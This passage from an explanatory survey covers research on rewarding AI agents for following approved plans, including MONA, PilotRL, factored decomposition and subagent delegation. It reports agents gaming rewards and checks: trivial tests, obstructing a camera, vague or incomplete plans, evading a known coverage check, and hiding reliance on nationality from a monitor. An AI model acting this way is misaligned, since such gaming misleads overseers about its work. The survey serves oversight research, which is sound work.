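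Their training starts with the plan. A language model scores it on criteria such as whether it covers every part of the question and whether someone could carry it out as written, and only the text of the plan affects the update. In the second stage, the agent receives only an outcome reward for its final answer. The same model does both jobs. Results for the 30-billion-parameter version on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, were as follows:

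| Training | Correct answers | Coverage of the question | Alignment with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward throughout | 44.0% | 36.0 | 61.2 |
| Plan stage only | 42.0% | 48.2 | 67.2 |
| Plan stage, then outcome stage | 46.0% | 50.2 | 67.0 |

The plans stayed about as good during the outcome stage, so training on results didn't make them vague. However, the plan scores may not be very reliable, because the paper lists what appears to be the same training variant twice, with identical success rates but alignment scores of 58.2 and 43.4. The gain in correct answers is also uncertain, since the paper's text gives 42.0% for the first row instead of 44.0%.

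*WebAnchor* did not measure whether the executor followed the plan. It describes its second stage as aligning the executor with the plan, but, as in HiPER, an executor that ignored the plan could earn the same reward. Repeating the first-step experiment after training, or swapping one good plan for another, could have tested this.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, measured adherence to plans. They first trained a model to follow plans written by a stronger model, partly by rewarding it for doing so. They then trained the same model to write good plans, and in the last stage rewarded it only for correct formatting and the overall result. Adherence rose in the first stage and remained stable through the last.

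Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether an agent that has learned to follow plans will keep doing so under outcome training. The result is encouraging, but the last stage was only one of four passes through the training data, which may have been too short for adherence to erode. The overall reward was also higher for efficient success than for success with detours, so it did not depend only on whether the agent completed the task.

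A bigger problem for anyone who approves plans is that the agent rewrote the rest of its plan after every step, even when the executor had departed from it. Adherence could therefore stay high even if the agent had abandoned the original plan, as with other scores that accept revised plans. The second stage also rewarded plans partly for how easily the executor could follow them.

Separate training can also discourage empty plans. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) points out that a poor plan may earn a high reward because a capable executor succeeds despite it. Its training method has a strong and a weak executor attempt each task with and without the plan, and rewards the planner according to how much the plan helped. A plan that said only "find the evidence" would probably earn little. However, the method doesn't give the executor a reason to follow the plan.

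### Replacing later results with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed keeping later results out of the reward for earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected later rewards. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it learns to maximize

immediate reward + approval

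The approval comes from an overseer, who judges how useful the step is likely to be without seeing what it leads to.

If we treat writing the plan as one step and carrying it out as another, the update described earlier becomes

E[ *A* · ∇ log π(*p* | *x*) + *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *x*, *p*) ]

*A* is the overseer's rating of the plan and *R* is the reward for the actions. Success no longer reinforces the plan, so training can't reshape the plan to suit the executor's later actions. But the second term is unchanged, so the executor can still learn to ignore the plan if that earns more reward. To prevent this, the overseer would also have to judge the executor's individual actions against the plan, which amounts to a direct reward for adherence.

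Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where an early step could make a later reward easier to obtain. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. An overseer model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests, and its programs did badly on separate tests. The model trained with MONA on the same rewards appeared less successful during training but wrote better programs.

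In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model's decisions still depended on nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. After MONA training, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

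The third setting was a simple game in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. An agent that took later rewards into account learned to obstruct the camera watching the hole to score twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to consider rewards further ahead to complete the task, so the method depends on a reasonably good overseer.

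The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed model finish the decision and then scoring the outcome, and nationality began to influence decisions again. This also matters for planners like the one in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, which is rewarded when an executor succeeds. An approver who comes to prefer plans that scored best in the past would bring back some of the same pressure.

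An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the reward for a single step. In early 2025, its developers advised against using it on the systems of that time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. They didn't measure whether agents followed a plan, and the overseer rated steps as the agent proposed them instead of approving a full list in advance.

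### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Direction of effect | Evidence | Plans or general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting rewards on reasoning and output | Monitorability falls | Two tasks, with predictions made before training | General reasoning |
| Varied data that includes instruction following | Monitorability rises; effect on reliance uncertain | Two small models | General reasoning |
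| Problems already seen in earlier training | Reasoning seems to matter less | One indirect measure | General reasoning |
| Updates that weaken the route from prompt to answer | Reliance holds up better; shortcuts become easier to see | Three tasks, small models | General reasoning |
| Mutual-information reward | Link between reasoning and output strengthens, less so when rewards directly conflict | Three settings and a harder one | General reasoning |
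| Pressure to write less | Faithfulness usually falls; monitorability mostly holds | Three models, 15 combinations | General reasoning |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Should limit changes in either direction | Calculation with invented numbers | Plans, in theory only |
| Plan training, then outcome training | Plan quality holds; adherence unknown | One set of search questions | Plans that nobody approved |
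| Adherence training, then plan training, then outcome training | Adherence holds | One study, with plans that changed during the task | Plans that nobody approved |
| Approval of each step in place of later results | Prevents exploits that span several steps; adherence unknown | Three simplified settings | Individual steps, with no approved plan |

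## Rewards for following plans and how they are gamed

If training on results makes shortcuts more common, an obvious remedy is to reward the agent for following its plan. In the earlier worked example, a bonus of 0.15 was enough to reverse the trend. But that calculation took the plan as given. An agent that writes its own plan can also earn the bonus by writing a plan that the shortcut satisfies:

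| What the agent does | Success | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a precise plan and follows it | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Writes a precise plan and takes the shortcut | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Writes a vague plan and takes the shortcut | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Writing a vague plan and taking the shortcut earns 0.10 more than following a precise plan, the same advantage the shortcut had before the bonus. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because the agent would collect it either way.

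### How much a plan rules out

Under the vacuous plan "understand the question, find information, answer", an agent that copies the city's press release and one that carefully compares two cities would both score 1 for adherence.

One way to detect such plans is to measure specificity, the share of plausible trajectories that a plan excludes. A trajectory is everything an agent does in one run.

specificity = 1 − (plausible trajectories that fit the plan) / (all plausible trajectories)

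Suppose that agents studying the low-emission zone differ in only four ways. They can compare it with any two of eight similar cities, with the national average or with nothing, which makes 30 options. They can choose among four periods, and they may or may not check nitrogen dioxide and hospital recording practices. That gives 30 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 480 trajectories:

| Plan | Trajectories that fit | Specificity |
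|---|---|---|
| Understand the question, find information, answer | 480 | 0% |
| Compare the zone with two similar cities | 448 | 6.7% |
| Compare the zone with two named cities | 16 | 96.7% |
| The four approved subquestions | 1 | 99.8% |

Naming the cities makes by far the largest difference and adds only a few words, so a plan can be both short and specific.

Some trajectories are much more likely than others, so a better estimate would come from running the agent many times without a plan and counting how many runs happen to fit the one it later proposes. If 70 of 100 such runs copy the press release, the plan "read the press release and repeat its verdict" has a specificity of only 30%, even though it sounds precise. An estimate from 100 runs is still rough, because even if none of them fits the plan, the true share could be as high as about 3%.

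Multiplying the bonus by specificity would fix the problem in the worked example. The vague plan would earn no bonus, so the agent would get 0.80 for taking the shortcut and about 0.85 for following a precise plan. But an agent could raise its specificity by adding details nobody cares about, such as a promise to open its sources in alphabetical order. Specificity also barely changes when a plan leaves out a step. If the agent drops the subquestion about recording practices, two trajectories fit the plan instead of one, and specificity falls from 99.8% to 99.6%.

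### Making the plan agree with the actions

Some training methods reward agreement between an agent's plan and its actions. *CRAFT* (2026), for example, rewards agreement between a plan and the resulting code or run, in addition to correct results and good tool use. Such a reward doesn't determine whether the plan or the actions should change when they disagree. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACT* that an agent can raise its agreement score by adapting the plan to justify a wrong action, or by carrying out a bad plan consistently.

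Cai and colleagues trained agents that operate phone apps. The "plan" is the agent's statement of its next tap or swipe, and nobody approved these statements. Their method compares both the statement and the action with a correct action from the training data, and gives no bonus for consistency between the two. If the statement is right and the action is wrong, training doesn't penalize the words of the statement, and it makes the correct action more likely after those words. If the action is right and the statement is wrong, training doesn't change the action to match the statement.

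With this method, a 9-billion-parameter model completed 69.0% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of phone agents, compared with 60.3% after ordinary training on the same reward. In a separate test, its actions matched its statements 89.7% of the time, up from 83.7%. Another version of the method pushed wrong actions towards the correct one without first checking that the statement was right, and the match rate fell to 80.0%.

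When an agent's actions don't match an approved plan, it is usually clear that the actions should change. It is less clear which should change when the agent writes the plan itself, or when the approved plan contains a mistake that the agent ought to report.

An agent can also make its plan and actions agree by doing the work before it writes the plan. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models to analyse a mathematics problem in a "preplan", then write a plan, then solve the problem. They expected that if they rewarded only correct answers, the preplan might have no effect on what followed, so they also rewarded plans that followed from the preplan. The model could earn this reward by working out the solution in the preplan and then repeating it as the plan.

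To discourage this, Wang and Zhang used fixed rules to score each preplan from 0 to 6 for signs of derivations or revealed answers, and reduced the reward when the score was too high. They also did not update the judge models during training. Their method gave the best result in 39 of 40 comparisons, but these measured answer accuracy, not whether the models relied on their preplans.

The health department's agent could similarly finish its research and then present a description of it as the plan. Both adherence and specificity would be high. The official could prevent this by requiring the plan before giving the agent access to any search tools.

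### Copying the plan word for word

In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for reasoning that matched their plans. The agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Each agent first wrote a plan listing its subquestions, then worked through them by writing reasoning, running a search and summarizing the results. Nobody approved the plans.

The main reward, *R*_answer, measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. The full reward is

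*R* = *R*_answer, if *R*_answer is above zero

*R* = 0.1 · *R*_format + 0.1 · *R*_plan, if *R*_answer is zero

The plan reward applies only when the answer is completely wrong. An agent that ignores its plan and answers correctly still gets full marks. The reward can therefore help an agent learn to plan, but it gives the agent no reason to keep following the plan once it can succeed without it.

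To calculate *R*_plan, the researchers compare each subquestion with the reasoning for that step and average the results. The comparison is an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. If a 10-word subquestion and a 30-word piece of reasoning share 6 words, the score is 12/40, or 0.30. Reasoning that only repeats the subquestion word for word scores 1.

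When Qian and colleagues used this score directly as the plan reward, training of a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 90. The model had started to copy its plan into its reasoning, and its average training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. They prevented the collapse by giving the full plan reward to any score above 0.25, so copying earned no more than ordinary reasoning about the subquestion.

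Even a bonus weighted at only 0.1 can cause this, because the training method rescales rewards within each group of attempts. Suppose all five attempts at a question fail, but all have the right format. Four contain ordinary reasoning with a 0.30 overlap with the plan and receive 0.13, while one copies the plan and receives 0.20. After rescaling, the copying attempt scores +2.0 and the others −0.5, the same as if one answer had been right and four wrong. The small weight therefore offers no protection against copying on questions the model can't yet answer.

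The researchers call the copying reward hacking, but the model's total score fell, so the copying brought no overall gain. A model could earn the final score of 0.1 from the format and plan bonuses alone, even with every answer wrong. The copying may have been partly a symptom of unstable training, which also affected several of their other models for different reasons.

The exact threshold mattered less than having one. Average accuracy was 43.0% with a threshold of 0.25, 42.0% with 0.5 and 41.6% with 0.75. Removing the plan reward lowered accuracy on questions that need several searches by 1.7 points for one model and 2.5 for another, so the reward seemed to help.

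The threshold doesn't stop vague plans, though. If a step says "find the relevant information" and the agent then writes "I need to find the relevant information", the two share four words and score 8/11, or 0.73. The agent can use the same wording for any question. The reward compares the plan with the agent's reasoning, not its searches, so an agent could also write about one subquestion and search for something else.

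In one of the paper's failed runs, a model had to name the singer of a song, and its plan did little more than restate the task. The first step was to find who sings the song, and the second was to "identify the singer". The model ran the same search twice, skipped the reasoning, and gave a name that did not appear in any of the results.

### Long plans, short plans and no plan

The way a reward combines credit for steps can also encourage plans of the wrong length. If it adds the credit up, longer attempts can earn more. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a training run in which phone agents earned 1 point for each successful step and 10 for completing the task, with no penalty for mistakes and a limit of 30 steps per attempt. An agent that finished in six successful steps would earn 16 points, while one that took 30 successful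 steps without finishing would earn 30. Comparisons between attempts came to depend mostly on accumulated step credit, and the researchers later added penalties for wrong actions and failed attempts.

If the reward is the share of planned steps completed, shorter plans are easier to satisfy. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which trains models to write plans for robots, avoids a similar problem by measuring progress against the length of a reference solution. A two-step plan that executes correctly would score 100% against its own length but only 20% against a ten-step reference. This works because the model can't change the reference. Liu and colleagues' log-based adherence scores divide by the number of phases in the plan, which was safe in their study because the agents didn't write the plan.

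DeepEval's *Plan Adherence* documents a ready-made metric in which a language model extracts a plan from the agent's recorded reasoning and scores how closely the agent's actions followed it. If the model finds no plan, the agent passes with a perfect score of 1, so an agent could pass by not stating a plan. According to the documentation, an unexpected perfect score usually means the agent's reasoning is missing from the record.

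In one of the metric's modes, a model answers three questions about the run. Half the score depends on whether the agent completed every step in order, and a quarter depends on whether it did anything major outside the plan. An agent that completed its whole plan but added one major check could therefore score at most 0.75, less than an agent that never stated a plan. Scoring a missing plan this way is a nuisance in a report that a person reads, but in a training reward it would teach the agent to stop writing plans. The judge used by Jia and colleagues is safer to copy because it has to report when it finds no plan.

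### Leaving out necessary work

A plan can also score better by leaving out a step that the task needs. *Win by Silence* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) studied this in 26 business venture plans written by language models. Nobody approved or carried out these plans, so the study is about how evaluators score plans, not whether agents follow them.

Each plan is a chain of stages. Stage *i* has a cost *c*ᵢ and a probability of success *p*ᵢ, and the last stage leads to a final value *V*. The scoring program works backwards from the end:

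*R*ᵢ = −*c*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ · *R*ᵢ₊₁, with *R*ₙ = *V*

Here *R*ᵢ is the expected value of the plan from stage *i* onwards. Now suppose someone deletes stage *k* from the middle of the plan and connects the stage before it directly to the stage after it, without changing any other numbers. The score changes by

Δₖ = (*p*₀ · *p*₁ · … · *p*ₖ₋₁) · [ *c*ₖ + (1 − *p*ₖ) · *R*ₖ₊₁ ]

The plan no longer has to pay for the stage or allow for the chance that it fails, but it still claims everything that was supposed to follow. For example, a company plans to build a medical device, get it approved and launch it, with a final value of $20 million:

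| Stage | Cost | Chance of success | Value from this stage onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a prototype | $0.5 million | 80% | $2.7 million |
| Get regulatory approval | $1 million | 50% | $4 million |
| Launch | $2 million | 60% | $10 million |

If the plan leaves out regulatory approval, its score rises by 0.8 × [1 + 0.5 × 10] = $4.8 million, from $2.7 million to $7.5 million. Only $0.8 million of this is saved cost, and the other $4 million comes from ignoring the risk that the regulator refuses. The plan is worse despite its higher score, because the company still needs approval.

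Deleting a stage lowers the score only when the rest of the plan is expected to lose enough money. In the 26 plans, 27 of the 57 possible deletions raised the score, and every plan had at least one that did.

Manchuliantsau then had a language model revise each plan five times to raise its score. The instructions allowed it to add, merge or remove stages but did not mention that leaving out work could help. For 21 of the 26 plans, the model found a higher-scoring version that claimed progress without including the work behind it, usually in its first or second revision. It found a higher-scoring version with no such gap for only one plan. The experiment used repeated revision rather than training, but training on the same score would create the same incentive.

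Asking a language model to judge the plans did not solve the problem. When shown the original plan and a version with a stage deleted, the judge rated the original as more complete in all 26 pairs, but still chose the shortened version as the better plan every time. Manchuliantsau attributes this to the omission improving the plan's apparent finances, which the judge could also see. The test used one kind of judge, which saw each pair once. When shown plans one at a time, the judge reported missing work in 25 of the 26 originals, so its warnings were of little use on their own.

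A coverage check worked better. It lists the changes that a plan claims to bring about, such as going from an unapproved product to an approved one, and withholds the score if the plan has a gap, meaning a change that no stage accounts for. When the revising model received this feedback, it repaired the plan in 47 of the 54 cases where the check had just withheld a score. The number of plans for which it produced a higher-scoring version without gaps rose from 1 to 13 of 26. However, it still produced higher-scoring versions with gaps for 17 plans.

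The check is much weaker against a model that knows how it works. In a further test, a model that knew the rules and could write the list of changes itself evaded the check on all six plans. Adding minimum costs based on outside data and requiring citations to source material reduced the number of evasive plans that outscored the honest version from six to three, but the model still evaded the check on all six.

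These results come from one scoring program and one small set of venture plans. Manchuliantsau is the paper's only author and is developing a commercial version of the method. The deletion formula is simple algebra and holds for any plan scored this way, but the rates could be quite different with other programs or plans. Rewards for adherence probably create a similar incentive to leave steps out, because an agent can't fail to follow a step that isn't in its plan. The health department's agent could avoid the awkward question about recording practices by leaving it out of its plan.

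### Teaching the executor with someone else's plans

If another system writes the plan, an agent can't raise its adherence score by making the plan easier and has to change its actions instead. In the first stage of PilotRL, Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both to write the plans and to score whether each action matched the current step. An action earned 2 points if it fully complied, 1 if it partly complied and 0 if it didn't.

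This protection ended in the second stage, when the agent learned to write the plans. DeepSeek-V3 scored each plan from 1 to 5 on whether it would achieve the goal, how easily the agent could carry it out, and whether its format was consistent. The score for ease depended partly on whether the agent's actions matched the plan, so a vague plan might score well on it. Plans with no content should score lower on achieving the goal, but Lu and colleagues did not measure how specific the plans were.

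The first training stage seems to have helped. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average task performance was 69.6 with all three stages, 66.7 without the first, and 67.3 when the researchers applied all the rewards at once. They suggest that the combined rewards gave conflicting signals because, early in training, the agent couldn't yet follow plans well enough to learn which ones were good.

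Training a separate planner and executor gave a lower score, 65.7. That setup also left out the final stage of joint training, so the comparison doesn't show that separation caused the drop.

Lu and colleagues tracked adherence during training for only one model, so the evidence that it lasted is narrower. In their experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the early plans, simulated the environment, scored adherence and judged the final results. An agent that learned to produce what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly could therefore look better on both adherence and results. A different judge, or a person reading a sample of the logs, would be a useful check.

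### Rewarding plans that help

Developers can also reward the planner for how much its plan helps, so that a poor plan earns no credit when a capable executor would have succeeded anyway. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, which compares one run with the plan and one without it, the plan earns

(1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, if the executor gets further with the plan than without it, and 0 otherwise

where *n* is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, *m* is the number it took with it, and α is 0.2. If the executor failed after 12 steps without the plan and succeeded in 9 with it, the plan would earn 1.2³, or 1.73. The planner receives the sum of the rewards from a strong executor and a weak one, neither of which changes during training. On household tasks, planners trained this way helped GPT-4.1 reach an average score of 84.0, compared with 81.5 for planners rewarded only for an executor's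 success.

Luck strongly affects the reward because each comparison uses single runs. If an executor succeeds half the time whatever the plan says, a useless plan will still get a reward in a quarter of comparisons. If the executor succeeds both times, the plan gets no reward, even if it made the work faster or easier to check.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combined this idea with a score for quality. Their planner writes reasoning about a coding or mathematics problem, and a frozen executor uses it to produce the answer. The reasoning is not an approved plan, but it has a similar role. The reward is

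0.5 × (result) + 0.5 × (quality of the reasoning) × (gain in the executor's success rate)

Suppose the executor succeeds in one of three attempts without the reasoning and in all three with it, so its success rate rises by 0.67. If a reward model rates the reasoning at 0.9 and the scored answer is right, the total reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.80. Well-written reasoning that doesn't change the executor's success rate earns only the 0.5 for the correct answer.

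Multiplying the quality score by the gain appeared to matter. With a 7-billion-parameter planner trained on the full reward, the executor solved 54.9% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% when the planner was trained only on results. When the researchers rewarded quality without multiplying it by the gain, the figure was 51.6%, lower than with no quality score. They think this planner learned to write coherent text that was too abstract for the executor to use, which is close to a vacuous plan.

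These differences are small, however. Estimating the gain from five runs instead of three should have made the reward more accurate, but the result fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. Some of the gap between the rewards may therefore be noise.

A planner can also be useful by solving the whole problem and handing over the answer, which leaves the executor nothing to do. Han and colleagues partly guard against this in coding, where their quality criteria penalize reasoning that reveals the finished program. Their criteria for mathematics have no similar penalty.

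The larger problem for someone approving plans is that a helpful plan isn't always the one they want. If comparing the cities makes the agent less likely to reach the verdict the grader expects, a reward for helpfulness will teach the planner to omit the comparison. These rewards discourage empty plans, but they don't protect steps that a person values for other reasons.

### Comparing the defences

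No single defence deals with all of these problems:

| Defence | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the plan before execution | Rewriting the plan to match what the agent did | Write a vague or incomplete plan at the start |
| Scoring specificity | Writing a plan that almost any run would satisfy | Add irrelevant details or leave out an unwelcome step |
| Checking coverage | Leaving out required work | List a step but do it badly |

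Locking the plan is the easiest option, since the system only has to save a copy before the agent starts work and score the log against it. This would remove the weakness in PilotRL, where the agent could revise the rest of its plan after every step. The system should still let the agent ask for approval of a new plan.

The evidence is weakest for specificity. None of the training methods described here rewarded it directly, although the results with abstract reasoning suggest that the problem is real. Specificity is also expensive to estimate because it requires many runs without a plan. To save money, developers could measure it on a sample of tasks to check whether the agent's plans are becoming vaguer during training.

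Of the three checks, only the coverage check has been tested directly, and the test showed that it depends on who writes the list of required work. If the agent writes the list, it can leave the same step out of both the list and the plan. An official could avoid this by listing the essential questions before reading the agent's proposal. For the low-emission zone, that list could be as short as "compare with cities that have no zone" and "check for changes in recording".

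## Answering subquestions in isolation from the whole task

Developers can hide the rest of the task from an executor instead of rewarding it for following the plan. Each subquestion goes to a model with an empty context, and a final step combines the answers. Suppose an executor receives only the question "Did hospitals in this city change how they recorded childhood asthma between 2019 and 2025?" It can't copy a verdict on the low-emission zone from a press release and then write an answer to fit, because the question doesn't reveal that the larger task calls for a verdict.

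Isolation helps enforce the plan, because a model answering one subquestion can't easily replace the plan with its own way of doing the whole task. But a model still has to write the subquestions and combine the answers, and that model usually has access to the whole task.

The idea goes back to Ought's work on "factored cognition", which Ought (2018) described as splitting hard questions into small, mostly context-free pieces that people could supervise without knowing "the big picture". One person with a computer can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics in 15 minutes, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks whether many contributions of that size could together solve problems that require such learning.

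### Factored decomposition

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether isolation makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. The model wrote the subquestions itself, and nobody approved them. Their method, factored decomposition, has three stages:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions, some of which may depend on the answers to others.
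2. The model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question or the other subquestions. It then copies these answers into any subquestions that need them, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
3. The model reads the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

One of the paper's examples asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed. It answers each one in a separate, fresh context, getting 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. In the last stage, it compares the years and answers yes.

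Suppose the user had added, "I think the answer is no." A model that works in a single context could give Paramore an earlier date to agree with the user. In factored decomposition, the model gives Paramore's date in a context that doesn't contain the user's opinion, so it can't adjust the date to match that opinion.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a middle method, in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in a single context. They used an early Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

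| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every worked example has the answer "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
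| Average of the two bias tests | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering subquestions in isolation gave the best result on every measure of faithfulness but the lowest accuracy of the three reasoning methods. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. An ordinary chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points, while isolated subquestions raised it by only 2.1.

The middle method did much better than chain of thought when the researchers inserted errors, but worse when they added a bias. The two tests measure different things, and inserting an error shows whether the final answer depends on the written text. When the text is a list of short facts, such as two dates, changing one fact often changes the answer, whether or not the model wrote the facts in isolation. Isolation gained 24 points over chain of thought on this test, and 19 of those points came simply from using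 subquestions.

The bias tests show whether the answer was affected by something the text doesn't mention. In a single context, the model can see the user's suggestion while it chooses and answers its subquestions, so it can write facts that lead to the suggested answer. The final answer may then depend heavily on the text even though the text leaves out the real reason, as in the loan-officer experiment. This explains how the middle method could do well on one test and badly on the other, but not why it was more easily swayed than an ordinary chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected a biased set of subquestions to be harder to write than biased free-form reasoning.

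Even with isolation, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, probably because the suggestion was still in the input when the model wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers.

A further test shows that isolation can reduce a bias simply by leaving out information. When users described their own views before asking for an opinion, the model disagreed with them in 14.7% of its answers under factored decomposition and 4.7% under chain of thought. A model that ignored the users' views would have disagreed half the time. But the researchers didn't count this as a gain in faithfulness. They found that the model openly reasoned about what the user would want to hear, and thought it probably agreed less often only because it failed to include the user's views in its subquestions.

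These results come from one model, which the researchers prompted, but didn't train, to break up questions. They left open whether such training would remove the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness.

### A million isolated steps

Later systems took isolation much further, mainly to make long tasks more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system used to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

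MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. Each call contains the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER counts the answers from several calls as votes and accepts a move once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are more likely to be wrong.

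If each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong answers to a step agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of completing *s* steps without an error is

( 1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ )⁻ˢ

Suppose the model makes one error in 1,000 answers. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and if it must lead by three, the chance is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and every step in the run was correct. Errors in individual answers weren't fully independent, since one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

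The researchers measured success rather than faithfulness to the strategy, but in this puzzle the strategy determines every move, so a run without errors also followed it perfectly. It is less clear how much the agents relied on the strategy they were given, because models most often suggested the same one when nobody gave them a strategy.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that giving each agent such a narrow job would make agents easier to audit and less able to collude, but they didn't test this. They also specified the steps in advance. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, models divided up the task themselves, with promising results.

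### Delegation to subagents

Isolated executors are now common in everyday agents. *MS-Eval* (2026) names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as products in which a main agent can hand subtasks to subagents, each with its own context. According to the paper, this should save time and keep the main agent's context from filling up. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subagents, and that Kimi K2.6 can direct up to 300. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models in the directing role. It measures how well they do the tasks, how many subagents run at once and how much time this saves. None of these measures shows whether the final answer depends on what the subagents found.

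Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, compared delegation with a single agent that did its own searches. They asked for simple facts in batches, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. In the delegating systems, an orchestrator, which acts as the planner, wrote a request for each fact and sent it to an executor with a fresh context. The orchestrator couldn't search the web and saw only the executors' final replies. Average accuracy for four models was as follows:

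| Set-up | Facts from before the models' training ended | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator told to delegate everything | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator free to answer from memory | 74% | 64% |

Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered accuracy on newer ones. The effect varied a lot between models. On recent economic growth, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% as a single agent to 35% when it had to delegate, while Qwen3-30B did better with full delegation in six of eight comparisons. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may delegate better.

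Stojanovska and colleagues measured accuracy and traced errors in the exchange between agents. Unlike Radhakrishnan and colleagues, they didn't test faithfulness by planting a hint or changing an executor's answer. Their examples still show what can go wrong when one model writes questions for another that isn't shown the task.

### Subquestions that give too much away

Isolation fails if the subquestion contains the original question or the expected answer. Sometimes developers include this information deliberately. In *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (2025), a study of multi-step questions, the prompt for each subquestion includes the original question and the full list of subquestions. This may help accuracy, but the model can then work out the final answer before it answers the subquestions.

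A planner can also add false information when it writes the subquestion. In the study of delegation, a user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its executor for the release year of a song with the same title. The executor correctly replied 2015, but the user needed 2026. When GPT-5 told executors what kind of work a recent title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. A single agent makes such mistakes too, but it can still see the user's request when the search results come back.

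These additions were unintentional mistakes about unfamiliar titles. A planner that has already reached a conclusion could do more harm by sending the executor a request such as "Confirm that hospitals did not change how they record asthma." The executor would probably look for supporting evidence and find some. The answer to one step would then contain information that belongs to another step, as with leakage in concept models.

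If an official has approved the subquestions, the software can prevent this by sending each one to an executor word for word. But even an approved subquestion can reveal the larger purpose. An executor asked how asthma admissions changed in the years before and after the zone opened can easily guess what the study is about. An auditor could check for this by showing a fresh model the subquestions without their answers and asking which verdict the planner seems to expect.

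### Subquestions that leave out too much

Sending approved subquestions word for word can also make them impossible to answer. In the plan for the low-emission zone, the second subquestion refers to "the same years" and the fourth to "those years". Someone reading the whole list understands both, but an isolated executor wouldn't know which years to look up. For isolation to work, the official would have to approve subquestions that each make sense on their own.

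Models make the same mistake. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their models sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then asked them again without fixing the problem.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build and improve AI agents, measured how often this kind of loss caused failures. Its orchestrator passes coding work to a subagent that sees only what the orchestrator writes in each request. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the subagent needed but never passed it on. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers attributed the failure to the subagent whenever it received the detail after writing the code. Among builds for reviewing compliance with rules, the average score was 0.18 when a detail was lost and 0.44 otherwise.

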